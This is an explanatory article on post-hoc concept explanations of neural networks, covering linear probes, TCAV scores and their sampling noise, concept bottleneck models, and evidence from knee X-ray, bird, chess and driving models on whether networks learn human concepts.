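# Post-hoc concept explanations and why they fail when a model has not learned the concepts

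## What it means to explain a trained network by concepts

A post-hoc concept explanation describes a trained neural network in terms of properties that people can recognise and label, such as "striped" or "bone spur". *Post-hoc* means that the researcher works on the network after its training, without having shaped that training. Such explanations are needed because training adjusts a very large number of internal values until the outputs match a set of examples, and nobody decides what any of those values should stand for. The trained network therefore contains long lists of unlabelled numbers, and a concept explanation attaches human labels to them.

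### A doctor's question about a bone spur

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a radiologist working with a network that grades knee osteoarthritis from X-rays. Radiologists grade its severity on a short scale by looking at features such as narrowed joint space and bone spurs (small outgrowths of bone at the edge of the joint). She might want to know whether the network classified the joint space as too narrow, and whether its grade would change if she told it that the image showed a bone spur. Both questions are about the network. The second concerns how changing a value inside its computation would affect the grade, not how a bone spur affects a knee.

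Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, called the layer's activations. We can split the network at any layer into a first part $h$, which turns the X-ray $x$ into activations $h(x)$, and a second part $g$, which turns those activations into a grade, $g(h(x))$. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to describe most concept methods in one notation. It defines a concept as a function that assigns every possible input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present).

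Nobody can write that function down for "bone spur", so in practice researchers work from labelled examples. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) define a concept by a set of such examples. The method is convenient because the examples need not come from the network's training data, and some of the experiments used about 30 images from a search engine. But a few dozen examples don't fully determine the concept, because they are compatible with a great many functions and only one of those is "bone spur".

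The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier or regression model that a researcher trains to predict the concept from a layer's activations while the network stays frozen. A linear probe computes $w \cdot h(x) + b$, where $h(x)$ is the layer's activations for input $x$, $w$ holds one weight per activation, and $b$ is a constant. The weights $w$ also define a direction in activation space. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction of this kind that separates examples with the concept from examples without it. A TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs whose score for that class would rise if their activations moved slightly along the CAV.

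The network was trained on one dataset, and the probe is trained on another, called the probing dataset. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's accuracy depends on both datasets, the network, and the type of probe. A figure like "85% accurate" therefore reflects all four, although people tend to read it as a fact about the network.

### Concepts after training, or during it

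A concept bottleneck model is a network trained to predict named concepts first and to compute its output from those predictions alone. In the knee task, it goes from the X-ray to predicted concepts to the grade ($x \to \hat{c} \to \hat{y}$). Koh and colleagues used ten concepts for this task, including bone spurs, joint space narrowing and calcification, all of which radiologists had labelled in the training data. They give one layer ten units and add a penalty during training whenever a unit departs from the radiologist's label for its concept. The doctor can then read the "bone spur" unit directly, or overwrite it and let the rest of the network recompute the grade. However, somebody must label the concepts before training starts.

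The ordinary network in Koh and colleagues' comparison had the same narrow layer but no such penalty. It was trained only to predict the correct grade. A post-hoc explanation of that network relies on the assumption that it learned the concepts anyway. They warn that post-hoc methods "can fail when the models do not learn these concepts".

The assumption is reasonable because radiologists use bone spurs and joint space directly when they assign a grade, so a network that grades well plausibly encodes something like them. But training rewards the correct grade regardless of how the network reaches it. If joint space alone predicts the grade nearly as well as joint space and spurs together, a network can ignore spurs with little loss of accuracy.

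Koh and colleagues also object that post-hoc methods "do not admit straightforward interventions on concepts". Even if a probe predicts bone spurs accurately, it is unclear how to alter the activations so that only the spur changes. They therefore treat an accurate probe as necessary but not sufficient for a post-hoc explanation, since without an intervention it is hard to check whether the concept affects the grade at all. Taken literally, the objection is a little too strong. Researchers can easily add a multiple of $w$ to the activations, and routinely do, but it is hard to know what else changes besides the concept.

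### Four claims inside "the network knows the concept"

The claim that a network "knows" a concept, such as a bone spur, combines four separate claims. The concept is *decodable* if a probe can predict it from the activations, for whatever reason, and a high probe score shows only this. It is *encoded* if the activations change consistently when the concept alone changes in the input. It is *learned* if training made the network encode it more than an untrained copy does. It is *used* if the network's output depends on that encoding.

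A concept that a network has learned or uses must also be encoded, but otherwise one of these claims can easily be true while another is false.

The network that grades by joint space and ignores spurs does not encode spurs, since painting one onto an X-ray leaves its activations unchanged. A probe for spurs may still score well, because spurs and narrow joints tend to occur in the same knees and the probe can predict spurs from joint space. Joint space is then a stand-in feature, a different property that the probe detects instead of the concept because the two are correlated in the probing dataset. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) give an example from language in *Beyond Decodability*. Many words almost always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe can predict "noun" or "verb" just by recognising the word. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,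 similarly distinguish a property that can be computed from activations from one that is encoded in them.

A network can encode a concept without being trained. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images of objects whose shape, texture and colour varied independently, and fed them to image networks with random weights. A linear classifier could read the colour perfectly from the upper layers. Because the three features varied independently, the classifier could not have inferred colour from shape or texture. The random layers had preserved the colour information in the images.

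A network can also learn a concept that its output does not use. For example, a knee network might have two branches at the end, one trained to report bone spurs and the other to report the grade. The network learns about spurs, but the grade branch need not use them, and overwriting the reported spur does not change the grade. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) deliberately created a similar case in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these networks with roughly 80% accuracy. Much of the information came from word representations learned in earlier training on other text.

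It is also easy to build a network that uses a concept without having learned it. If we freeze the random layers from the colour experiment and train only a final layer to name colours, the output depends on an encoding of colour that training did not create.

Finally, a network can use a concept that a linear probe cannot decode. Suppose one activation is 1 when there is a spur on the inner side of the knee and 0 otherwise, a second activation encodes the outer side in the same way, and the concept is "a spur on exactly one side". A linear probe with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and bias $b$ must give a positive result for (1,0) and (0,1), and adding those two conditions yields $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. It must give a negative result for (0,0) and (1,1), which yields $w_1 + w_2 + 2b < 0$. No choice of weights and bias satisfies both. The next layers of the network are not restricted to linear operations,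 so they can compute the concept and use it to adjust the grade.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe a practical example in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions in their activations). A network was trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" against "theirs" reached 99%. A disc's colour depends on both who owns it and whose turn it is, combined in a way that a linear probe cannot compute. The researchers had first probed for the wrong human concept, and the low score was their only sign of the mistake.

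*Representation in large language models* (2025) draws a related philosophical distinction between an internal state carrying information about something and the system being able to exploit that information. It treats successful probing as a test of both. Probing seems too weak a test of the second, because the probe is a separate model with its own weights, and the network's later layers may have no weights that read the same direction. Barez and colleagues mention information left over from earlier processing that later computation never uses.

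### What a probe and an edit return in five cases

Answering the doctor's second question requires changing an internal value of the network and observing how the output changes. With a linear probe, the obvious edit is to move a layer's activations along the probe's direction and recompute the grade. The result depends on whether and how that layer represents the concept.

| State of the concept at the layer | Linear probe, scored on new examples | Edit along the probe's direction |
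|---|---|---|
| Not encoded, and no stand-in feature | Near chance | Arbitrary: any change in the output has nothing to do with the concept |
| Not encoded, but a stand-in feature is | High, as long as the correlation holds | Changes the stand-in feature; the output responds if the network uses that feature |
| Encoded but unused | High, if the encoding is linear | No response, if the direction disturbs nothing else |
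| Encoded and used, in a non-linear form | Often low | Weak or erratic |
| Encoded and used along one direction | High | Moves the output as the concept itself would |

The method was designed only for the case in the last row. The TCAV score, for instance, depends on the slope of the class score along one fixed vector, and that slope measures sensitivity to the concept only if the vector isolates the concept.

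The numbers in the other rows can still look good. Fitting a probe always produces a direction, even if the model has not learned the concept. Kim and colleagues note that even a random set of images yields a concept activation vector (CAV), so they add a significance test. The probe also has to be scored on new examples, because success on the examples used to fit it means little. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted probes for 148 concepts on 100 images each, in a layer with far more activations than images, and every probe separated its own training examples perfectly.

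A low score on new examples is at least a visible failure, but its cause is ambiguous. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that a probe does poorly both when the concept is absent and when the network encodes it non-linearly. An edit does not resolve this ambiguity. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists language models that encode the days of the week in a circle. If the days are equally spaced, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in nearly the opposite direction to the step from Thursday to Friday, and the seven steps of a full week add up to zero. No single direction represents "one day later", so an edit that assumes one will work for some days and fail for others.

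High scores are easier to misinterpret, because three different situations produce them. In one, the network encodes the concept but does not use it, and an edit helps to identify this case. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer network on images without a certain microscope artifact, then examined it on images into which they had inserted the artifact. The early layers encoded the artifact because it was visible in the images, but the last few layers filtered it out. Editing the artifact's direction in an early layer of such a network should have little effect on the diagnosis. However, an edit can also leave the output unchanged when the network does use the concept, because the network may hold the same information in several places.

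Editing the activations does not reveal that a probe has found a stand-in feature, and it may make the false explanation more convincing. In the network that grades by joint space, the "bone spur" probe scores well, but its direction is that of joint space, so pushing the activations along it raises the grade. A doctor who sees both an accurate probe and a successful intervention can reasonably conclude that the network uses bone spurs to grade, even though it has never encoded them.

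Even when a network uses a concept, a probe may find a different direction from the one the network uses. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) probed the language model Llama-2-7B for people's birth years, because earlier work had found a direction along which the model uses this information. Edits along the direction found by the most accurate probe barely changed the output. A probe with a penalty on large weights decoded the year less accurately, but edits along its direction did change the output. If an edit has no effect, then, the network may not use the concept, or the probe may have missed the direction the network uses.

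## How a concept activation vector is computed and scored

Kim and colleagues introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures how a network's decisions respond to a concept's direction. It produces one number for each pair of a concept and a class, such as "striped" and "zebra".

Been Kim, the method's lead author, wrote on a slide for a talk that TCAV gives a concept's importance "if and only if your network has learned about it", as quoted by the software company Domino Data Lab. The calculation does not check this condition, and it returns a score whether or not the network has learned the concept.

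### From two sets of images to a vector

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to the class "zebra". She collects a positive set of images that show stripes and a negative set, usually of random photographs. A few stripes in the negative set do little harm, but the method depends on stripes being the only systematic difference between the two sets, because the two sets are its only information about what "striped" means.

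Next she chooses a layer and records its activations $h(x)$ for every image. This assumes that the concept has a direction at that layer. The choice of layer affects the result. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Martin, 2019), a Cambridge master's thesis on the reliability of TCAV, found that scores for the same concept and class were generally higher in later layers.

She then fits a linear probe, here a classifier that tells the two sets apart. The CAV is its weight vector $w$, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the sets and points towards the positive examples, scaled to length one:

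$$v = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

A concept activation vector represents a concept with the same single direction in every image, so it cannot capture a concept that the network encodes in a circle, such as the days of the week.

The most important assumption is that the vector represents something, because any two sets of images yield a vector. Perfect separation of the examples does not show that the vector is meaningful, since the layers Martin tested in the image network Inception v3 have at least 81,920 activations each and there are only about 100 images. Martin also trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of random image sets and found, from their accuracy on held-out images, that they had learned nothing meaningful. The remaining steps of TCAV don't use the classifier's accuracy, so the analyst has to discard bad vectors herself. Checking accuracy removes only concepts that can't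 be decoded from the activations.

The classifier also adds some instability. It is usually a support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Martin shows on synthetic data that removing one of those examples can change the vector's direction considerably. The standard software also trains the classifier with a randomised procedure, and Martin got surprisingly different vectors from the same images by changing only the random seed.

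A simpler variant avoids both problems by subtracting the average activations of the negative set from those of the positive set:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{h}_{\text{neg}}$$

This difference of means involves no random seed, and each image contributes only its share of an average. Martin recommends it as the most consistent option. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that a ridge regression classifier (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) gives nearly the same direction when the penalty is strong and the two sets are equally large. But like the classifiers, the difference of means produces a vector for any two sets, because two sample averages are practically never identical.

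### From a vector to a score

The analyst now takes an image $x$ of a zebra and asks how the zebra score would change if its activations moved slightly along $v$. If $g_k$ is the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into the score for class $k$, the answer is the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{g_k(h(x) + \varepsilon v) - g_k(h(x))}{\varepsilon} = \nabla g_k(h(x)) \cdot v$$

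The gradient $\nabla g_k$ gives how fast the class score rises with each activation, and its dot product with $v$ gives how fast the score rises along $v$. A positive $S$ means moving the activations slightly along $v$ raises the zebra score.

This step assumes that a small push in activation space is equivalent to making the picture slightly stripier, which may not be true. It also assumes that the slope at the image's own position is representative of larger changes. Martin tested the second assumption on 150 zebra images. The slope was positive for 146 of them, and the probability of "zebra" rose for most images as the push grew, although it briefly fell first for some.

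The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive slope:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Here $X_k$ is the set of images of class $k$. Only the sign of $S$ affects the score, so a slope of 0.001 counts as much as a slope of 3. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one could also use the magnitudes.

A neutral concept should have a TCAV score of about 0.5. A score of 0 means that a push towards the concept would not raise the class score for any image in the class. Unless the slopes are exactly zero, the push consistently lowers the class score, which is a strong effect. Martin found a score of 0 for "banded" and "zebra", but took it to mean that the concept was minimally predictive.

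Many of the results that Kim and colleagues report come from relative CAVs, which replace the random photographs with examples of rival concepts. To test stripes against dots and mesh, for example, the negative set consists of dotted and meshed images. This helps with related concepts such as brown and black hair, whose ordinary CAVs point in similar directions. However, the result is only a comparison. With the difference of means, before any rescaling, the relative vector for stripes against dots is the stripes vector minus the dots vector, so its slope is also the difference of their slopes:

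$$S_{\text{stripes, dots}} = S_{\text{stripes}} - S_{\text{dots}}$$

If stripes have a slope of −1 and dots a slope of −2, the relative slope is +1, so stripes get a high relative score for a class they count against.

There is decent evidence that TCAV works when the network has learned the concept. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then removed the captions to measure how much each network had relied on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the picture's TCAV score was high. For cucumbers, both reliance on the picture and its TCAV score increased as more captions were wrong. But both the picture and the caption were in the training data and helped to predict the class, so the experiment did not test a concept that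 the network had no reason to learn.

### A network with two activations

A small example shows how a concept's score behaves when the concept can be decoded from a layer but does not affect the network's output. Suppose the layer has two activations. The first, $h_1$, is +1 for a knee with a narrowed joint and −1 otherwise. The second, $h_2$, is +1 for a left knee and −1 for a right knee. The network's output for "severe" is $3h_1$, so its gradient with respect to the two activations is $(3, 0)$ for every X-ray. Suppose that half of left knees and half of right knees have narrowed joints.

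Suppose each set of examples for the concept "narrowed" contains as many left knees as right knees. The positive examples then average $(1, 0)$ and the negative examples average $(-1, 0)$. The difference of means is $(2, 0)$, which gives $v = (1, 0)$ after scaling. So $S = 3 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 3$ for every X-ray, and the TCAV score is 1. A few extra left knees in one set would tilt the vector slightly, but its first component would stay large and positive, so the score would not change.

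A probe for the concept "left knee" is 100% accurate because $h_2$ separates the two sets perfectly. If exactly half of the knees in each set are narrowed, the vector is $(0, 1)$ and $S = 0$ for every X-ray. The TCAV score is the fraction of X-rays with $S > 0$, so it is 0, the same as for a concept that makes every knee look less severe. *$\alpha$-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) points out this defect in the definition.

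Real samples are rarely so balanced. Suppose 16 of 30 left knees and exactly half of the right knees are narrowed. The average of $h_1$ over the left knees is then $(16 - 14)/30 \approx 0.067$, the vector is roughly $(0.03, 1)$, and $S \approx 0.1$ for every X-ray, so the TCAV score is 1. If 14 left knees are narrowed instead, $S \approx -0.1$ and the score is 0, so a difference of two X-rays changes the score from its maximum to its minimum.

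Larger samples shrink the tilt, but its sign remains random. In the statistical model of Schnoor and colleagues, a neutral concept's score for a single input has a variance of 1/4, the largest possible for a number between 0 and 1, no matter how many examples are used to compute the vector.

### Repeated runs and the significance test

Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the whole calculation, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random negative examples in each run. They then apply a two-sided t-test to the resulting scores. If $\bar{T}$ is the average score over $m$ runs and $s_T$ the standard deviation, the test statistic is

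$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s_T / \sqrt{m}}$$

A test statistic far from zero means that the average score differs from 0.5 by more than the variation between runs would explain, and the concept is then accepted as related to the class. The significance threshold is half the usual one, a Bonferroni correction for testing two hypotheses. In one layer of an image network, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras, but the test excluded it.

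The toy network shows why this should work. If every run used new left knees and new right knees, "left knee" would score 1 in about half of the runs and 0 in the others, while "narrowed" would score 1 every time. The average for "left knee" would be near 0.5, so the test would usually reject that concept.

The number of runs matters a lot because scores from only a few runs can agree by chance, just as two coin flips match half of the time. The sample code in Kim and colleagues' software package sets the number of random experiments to 2, presumably to keep the demonstration short, but two matching scores are poor evidence.

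In a real network the gradient differs from image to image, so scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but they still vary from run to run. Martin ran the original software five times per concept, with the same pool of positive images and new negatives each time, and the scores spread widely. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) studied this variation systematically in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. They kept the positive set fixed, drew between 10 and 300 negatives per run, and computed 50 vectors for each number of negatives, using networks that process images, tables, text, and images paired with text.

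The variance of the vector, summed over its components, and the variance of the slope $S$ for a given image both fell roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of negatives. The variance of the TCAV score often dropped at first and then levelled off. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline images, whose slopes are so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector's direction flips their sign. In one of the worst cases, a network that predicts income from personal records, the curve they fitted for the concept "female" with a support vector machine levels off at a variance of 0.071, or a standard deviation of about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

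Wenkmann and Garreau call the $1/N$ decline universal, which seems too strong for the support vector machine. In one layer of the image network ResNet-50, their fitted curve for the difference of means falls from about 0.73 at 10 negatives to 0.03 at 300, while the curve for the support vector machine falls only from about 0.79 to 0.50. Randomness in fitting the classifier, which Martin noticed, could explain why the second curve doesn't fall further. But varying the random starting point hardly mattered when Wenkmann and Garreau tested it on tabular data.

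The recommended way to get a stable vector is to use the difference of means with as many negative examples as the budget allows. For a stable TCAV score, it is to divide the negatives among many runs and average the scores, because the average of $m$ independent runs has $1/m$ of the variance of one run.

Schnoor and colleagues dispute the second recommendation because a vector fitted on fewer examples is noisier. If one vector fitted on all the examples gives the correct sign for a concept with a weak positive effect 98% of the time, then in their model vectors fitted on a fifth of the examples each give the correct sign only 81% of the time. Splitting the examples therefore makes the score less variable but lowers its expected value from 0.98 to 0.81, closer to neutral.

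One proposal fits a single vector on all the examples and replaces each image's 0-or-1 contribution with $\Phi(S/\tau)$, where $S$ is the image's slope, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of $S$ across repeated samples of examples, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An image whose slope is near zero then contributes about 0.5, and one with a clearly positive slope contributes nearly 1. This uses the data better, but it does not make neutral concepts score 0.5. For a single image and a neutral concept, the new score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it exceeds 0.9 a tenth of the time. On bird photographs, the smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts.

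### The noise that repeated runs leave in place

The significance test cannot distinguish a real effect from one caused by a chance feature of the positive examples, because Kim and colleagues redraw only the negative examples. Labelled positives are scarce, so every run uses the same ones. The tutorial for Captum, a software library for interpreting networks, also reuses its positives, pairing one "striped" set with two different random sets.

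In the toy network, the first component of the difference-of-means vector for "left knee" is the average of $h_1$ over the positives minus its average over the negatives. Each $h_1$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its average over $n$ knees has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.18 for 30 positives and 0.045 for 500 negatives. Redrawing the negatives therefore leaves out the larger source of noise, which is the choice of positives.

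Suppose 18 of the 30 left knees are narrowed. A split at least this uneven occurs 36% of the time by chance. The positives then average $(18 - 12)/30 = 0.2$, and the slope can turn negative only if more than 300 of the 500 right knees in a run are narrowed. That happens less than once in 100,000 runs. All 500 runs will almost certainly give a TCAV score of 1, and the analyst will conclude that the network uses the side of the knee to grade severity.

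A much smaller chance imbalance is enough for the concept to pass the test. If 16 of the 30 left knees are narrowed, about 93% of the runs score 1, which a test over 500 runs easily distinguishes from 0.5. The test works as intended only if exactly 15 are narrowed, which has a 14% chance of happening, so this concept passes about 86% of the time even though the model does not use it. More runs do not help, because they only give a more precise average score for the same 30 knees.

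The toy network exaggerates the false score because all its X-rays share one gradient. In a real network, an accidental tilt would flip the sign for only some images, and the average might be 0.6 instead of 1. But the test only checks whether the average differs from 0.5, and with 500 runs it can detect small differences.

The analysis by Wenkmann and Garreau does not close this gap. For the difference of means, they prove that the total variance of the vector equals the total variance of the negatives' activations divided by $N$. The formula has no term for the positives because Wenkmann and Garreau treat the positive set as fixed. It correctly describes how much the vector varies across reruns with the same positives, but not how much it would change with thirty other left knees. As $N$ grows, the vector in the example converges but still contains the accidental 0.2.

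Schnoor and colleagues treat both sets as random samples in their 2025 paper and obtain

$$\text{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_{\text{pos}}}{n_{\text{pos}}} + \frac{\Sigma_{\text{neg}}}{n_{\text{neg}}}$$

where each $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in one set. For the first component of the "left knee" vector this gives $1/30 + 1/500 \approx 0.035$, and the positives account for 94% of it. An analyst who follows the advice to add negatives is reducing the other 6%.

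The noise from the positives also appears in real networks. In an appendix, Wenkmann and Garreau vary the number of positive examples. For all four kinds of data, the vectors generally become more stable as that number grows. But Martin found in one example that the choice of negatives caused most of the variation and the choice of positives little. Martin's runs each drew 34 training images from the same pool of 50, however, so any two runs shared at least 18 positives, which would hide much of the positives' contribution.

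The cleanest fix is to use new positive images in every run, or to divide the existing ones into separate groups, although thirty images make only six groups of five. Resampling the same thirty images with replacement needs no new images, but it does not fix the t-test. In the example with 18 narrowed knees, about 86% of such runs would score 1, so the average over 500 runs would be about 0.86, which is still significantly different from 0.5. The percentage of runs that agree is more informative. Agreement in 86% of runs is weak evidence, whereas "narrowed" would score 1 in every run.

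The smoothed score of Schnoor and colleagues gives about the same figure, 0.86, from a single vector, provided $\tau$ includes the noise from the positive examples. If the analyst estimates $\tau$ by redrawing only the negative examples, the score exceeds 0.9999. All these repairs address random sampling error. When the tilt comes from a real correlation, such as the one between bone spurs and narrowed joints, new samples reproduce it.

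## How well trained networks encode the concepts people ask about

Networks learn some human concepts through ordinary training but not others. A chess network trained without any human games encodes many of the ideas that chess players use, while several models that can answer questions about street scenes hardly encode which way a pedestrian is walking. Reducing the sampling noise in a concept activation vector does not help in the pedestrian case, because the layer has no direction in its activation space that represents the concept.

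### Why training may leave a concept out

The simplest reason a network may not encode a concept is that its task does not require the concept. For example, a network that only has to tell zebras from cabs does not need to count legs.

A network can also rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Koh and colleagues deliberately created one by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Each of 200 species got its own type of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. For the test, they shuffled the backgrounds. An ordinary network then misclassified 63% of the birds, compared with 48% for a concept bottleneck model trained to predict attributes such as wing colour. The ordinary network had evidently relied more on the background. Training on attributes probably reduced this reliance without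 eliminating it, since the bottleneck model's error rate was still high.

Several concepts may also end up merged into one feature. Suppose the arthritis grade depends only on the sum of spur severity $a$ and joint narrowing $b$. The network can store the single number $s = a + b$ and grade perfectly well. If $a$ and $b$ have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$\text{corr}(s, a) = \sqrt{\frac{1 + \rho}{2}}$$

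This is 0.71 if spurs and narrowing are unrelated and 0.87 if $\rho = 0.5$, so a probe for spurs would do fairly well on a network that cannot tell a spur from a narrow joint. The network does encode spurs in the sense that $s$ changes when a spur appears, but it has no separate value for spurs to read or edit.

### Probes on knees, birds and rooms

Koh and colleagues measured how well linear probes recover concepts from networks that were not trained on them. The knee task had 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, and no patient appeared in both the training and the test data. They fine-tuned an image network, pretrained on everyday photographs, to predict the arthritis grade. They then fitted probes for ten concepts after every block and on the fully connected layers that follow, and reported results from the best location, which was the last block. The bird task had 11,788 photographs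 and 112 yes-or-no attributes, and they probed only one layer.

| Measure | Probes on the ordinary network | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Knee concepts, root mean squared error (RMSE) | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Knee concepts, correlation with the labels | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Bird attributes, error rate | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Bird attributes, F1 score | 0.77 | 0.92 |

The F1 score combines the share of true attributes that a probe detects with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. It is more informative than the error rate because most birds lack most attributes, so a probe that always predicted "absent" would have a fairly low error rate.

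The probes in the knee experiment recovered roughly half of the variation in the concepts, which is better than their RMSE of 0.68 may suggest. Koh and colleagues rescaled each concept to a standard deviation of 1, so always guessing the average would give an RMSE of about 1, and an RMSE of 0.68 leaves $0.68^2 \approx 46\%$ of the variance unexplained. The bottleneck model, which was trained directly on the concept labels, still left $0.53^2 \approx 28\%$ unexplained. Training on the concepts therefore reduced the unexplained variance by only about 18 percentage points.

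They also tried a self-explaining neural network, which learns its own concepts under constraints that keep them diverse and smooth, without anyone specifying what the concepts should mean. Probes on its concept layer did no better on the knee task, with an RMSE of 0.68, so designing the network to be interpretable did not make it learn the radiologists' concepts. However, this layer had only ten units, so the probes had far fewer inputs than they had from the last block of the ordinary network.

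The benchmark does not show that the ordinary networks had failed to learn the concepts. It has no untrained network for comparison, so the knee score could reflect a great deal of learning or very little. The labels are also a problem because Koh and colleagues assigned the bird attributes by species. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. The ordinary network identified the species correctly in more than 80% of the photographs, so a probe could infer wing colour from the species even if the network encoded nothing about wings.

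The knee labels have a milder version of the same defect. Radiologists assessed most of the concepts only in participants who showed arthritis at some point, and the researchers filled in zeros for everyone else. A probe that merely detects a healthy knee therefore gets many of the labels right. Both defects can inflate the probes' scores, so the networks may encode the concepts less well than the table suggests.

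Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how hard it is to learn the concepts used in explanations. Explaining a network's "bathroom" prediction by the concept "bathtub" assumes that the network detects bathtubs and uses them to recognise bathrooms. If bathtubs are harder to detect than bathrooms, the network probably recognises bathrooms in some other way.

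To test how well networks encode concepts, researchers trained linear classifiers to detect them from the activations of a standard image network. They compared the results with how well networks predict the classes themselves. The measure was average precision, which is higher when a detector ranks images with the concept or class above images without it. The median was 7.6% for concepts used to explain scenes such as "bathroom" and 37.5% for the scenes. For birds, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. One existing method explained "bathroom" by toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors. The bathroom class scored 43.3%, while toilets scored 39.9%, bathtubs 11.1% and screen doors 9.6%.

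The comparison puts the concepts at a disadvantage in two ways. The class scores come from networks trained on those classes, whereas the concept scores come from linear classifiers trained on fixed activations. Ramaswamy and colleagues also rescaled the scores as if each concept were as rare as a class, which is 1 image in 200 for birds. Consider a detector that flags 80% of the images that show a concept and 5% of those that don't. If a fifth of the images show the concept, 80% of the flagged images are correct. If 1 in 200 do, only 7% are. A network may well use a common attribute that it could not detect reliably if the attribute were that rare. The result is a good reason to doubt an explanation that relies on bathtubs, but it does not show that the network does not encode them.

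In another experiment, which is harder to dismiss, they used two probing datasets to compute two concept activation vectors for each of 32 concepts in the same network. The vectors detected their concepts well, scoring above 85% on average, where guessing gives 50%. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, so they were almost perpendicular. If the network had one clear direction for "ceiling", two sets of ceiling photographs should give roughly the same vector. Noise in fitting the vectors may explain part of the disagreement, but the datasets also differ in what appears alongside each concept.

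### Networks that do encode human concepts

The best evidence that networks can learn human concepts without being taught them comes from chess. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied a DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. They fitted linear probes at all 20 layers of its network and at many points during training. They probed for quantities that the chess program Stockfish 8 calculates, such as king safety and threats, and for 116 other concepts, such as forks and pins. They trained most probes on around 100,000 positions from human games.

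Early in training, the probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall score for a position. After 64,000 training steps, they explained more than 75% of its variance from the tenth layer. The positions and the fitting procedure stayed the same, so the improvement must come from changes in the network. Because an early checkpoint serves as the untrained copy, this is evidence that the network learned something closely related to the score. As further controls, McGrath and colleagues fitted probes to the raw board and to random numbers, and repeated the analysis on a second training run with very similar results.

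Chess is a favourable case because Stockfish's programmers chose these quantities to help evaluate positions, which AlphaZero's network also learns to do. A shortcut is also unlikely to last long in self-play, because the opponent improves too. A knee network is under no comparable pressure to separate bone spurs from joint space.

The probes could not recover every concept. The number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop was hard to predict at every layer, and scores for a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. Most of the failures involved pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect their method caused these failures, because they penalised probes for using many activations, and a concept that involves many pawns needs more activations.

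Part of the gap between one probe's scores and its Stockfish labels reflected a real difference between AlphaZero's concepts and Stockfish's. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe rated a position better for White than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's score for a position does not need to include such exchanges because its search procedure handles them, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently takes them into account.

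The results for driving are more mixed. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tests five small models that combine an image encoder with a language model and answer questions about pictures. It uses a driving simulator to produce sets of images that differ in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian is present or which way the pedestrian is walking. A probe that separates these images on an unfamiliar map therefore gives good evidence that the model encodes the concept, not just that the concept is decodable.

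Probes detected the presence of a pedestrian almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres and less well further away. Walking direction was much harder to decode. Probes on activations averaged over the whole image scored poorly at every layer of every model. Keeping the left and right parts of the image separate made the direction partly decodable in the image encoder at 5 metres, but scores fell in later layers. The model trained specifically on driving showed broadly the same pattern as the others.

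Theodoridis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of wrong answer. In what they call a perceptual failure, the last layer does not linearly encode the information needed to answer. In a cognitive failure, the last layer does encode it, but the model still answers incorrectly.

Their approach is most convincing at the last layer, where only one linear step remains before the model outputs a word. If $h$ is the final activation vector, the model scores "left" above "right" when $(u_{\text{left}} - u_{\text{right}}) \cdot h > 0$, where each $u$ is a fixed set of weights for one word. This comparison is itself a linear probe, so if no linear probe can distinguish left from right using $h$, the model can't either, even if $h$ encodes the direction non-linearly. A low probe score is much harder to interpret in earlier layers.

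### What a low probe score can mean

A low score has at least six possible causes, and each calls for a different check.

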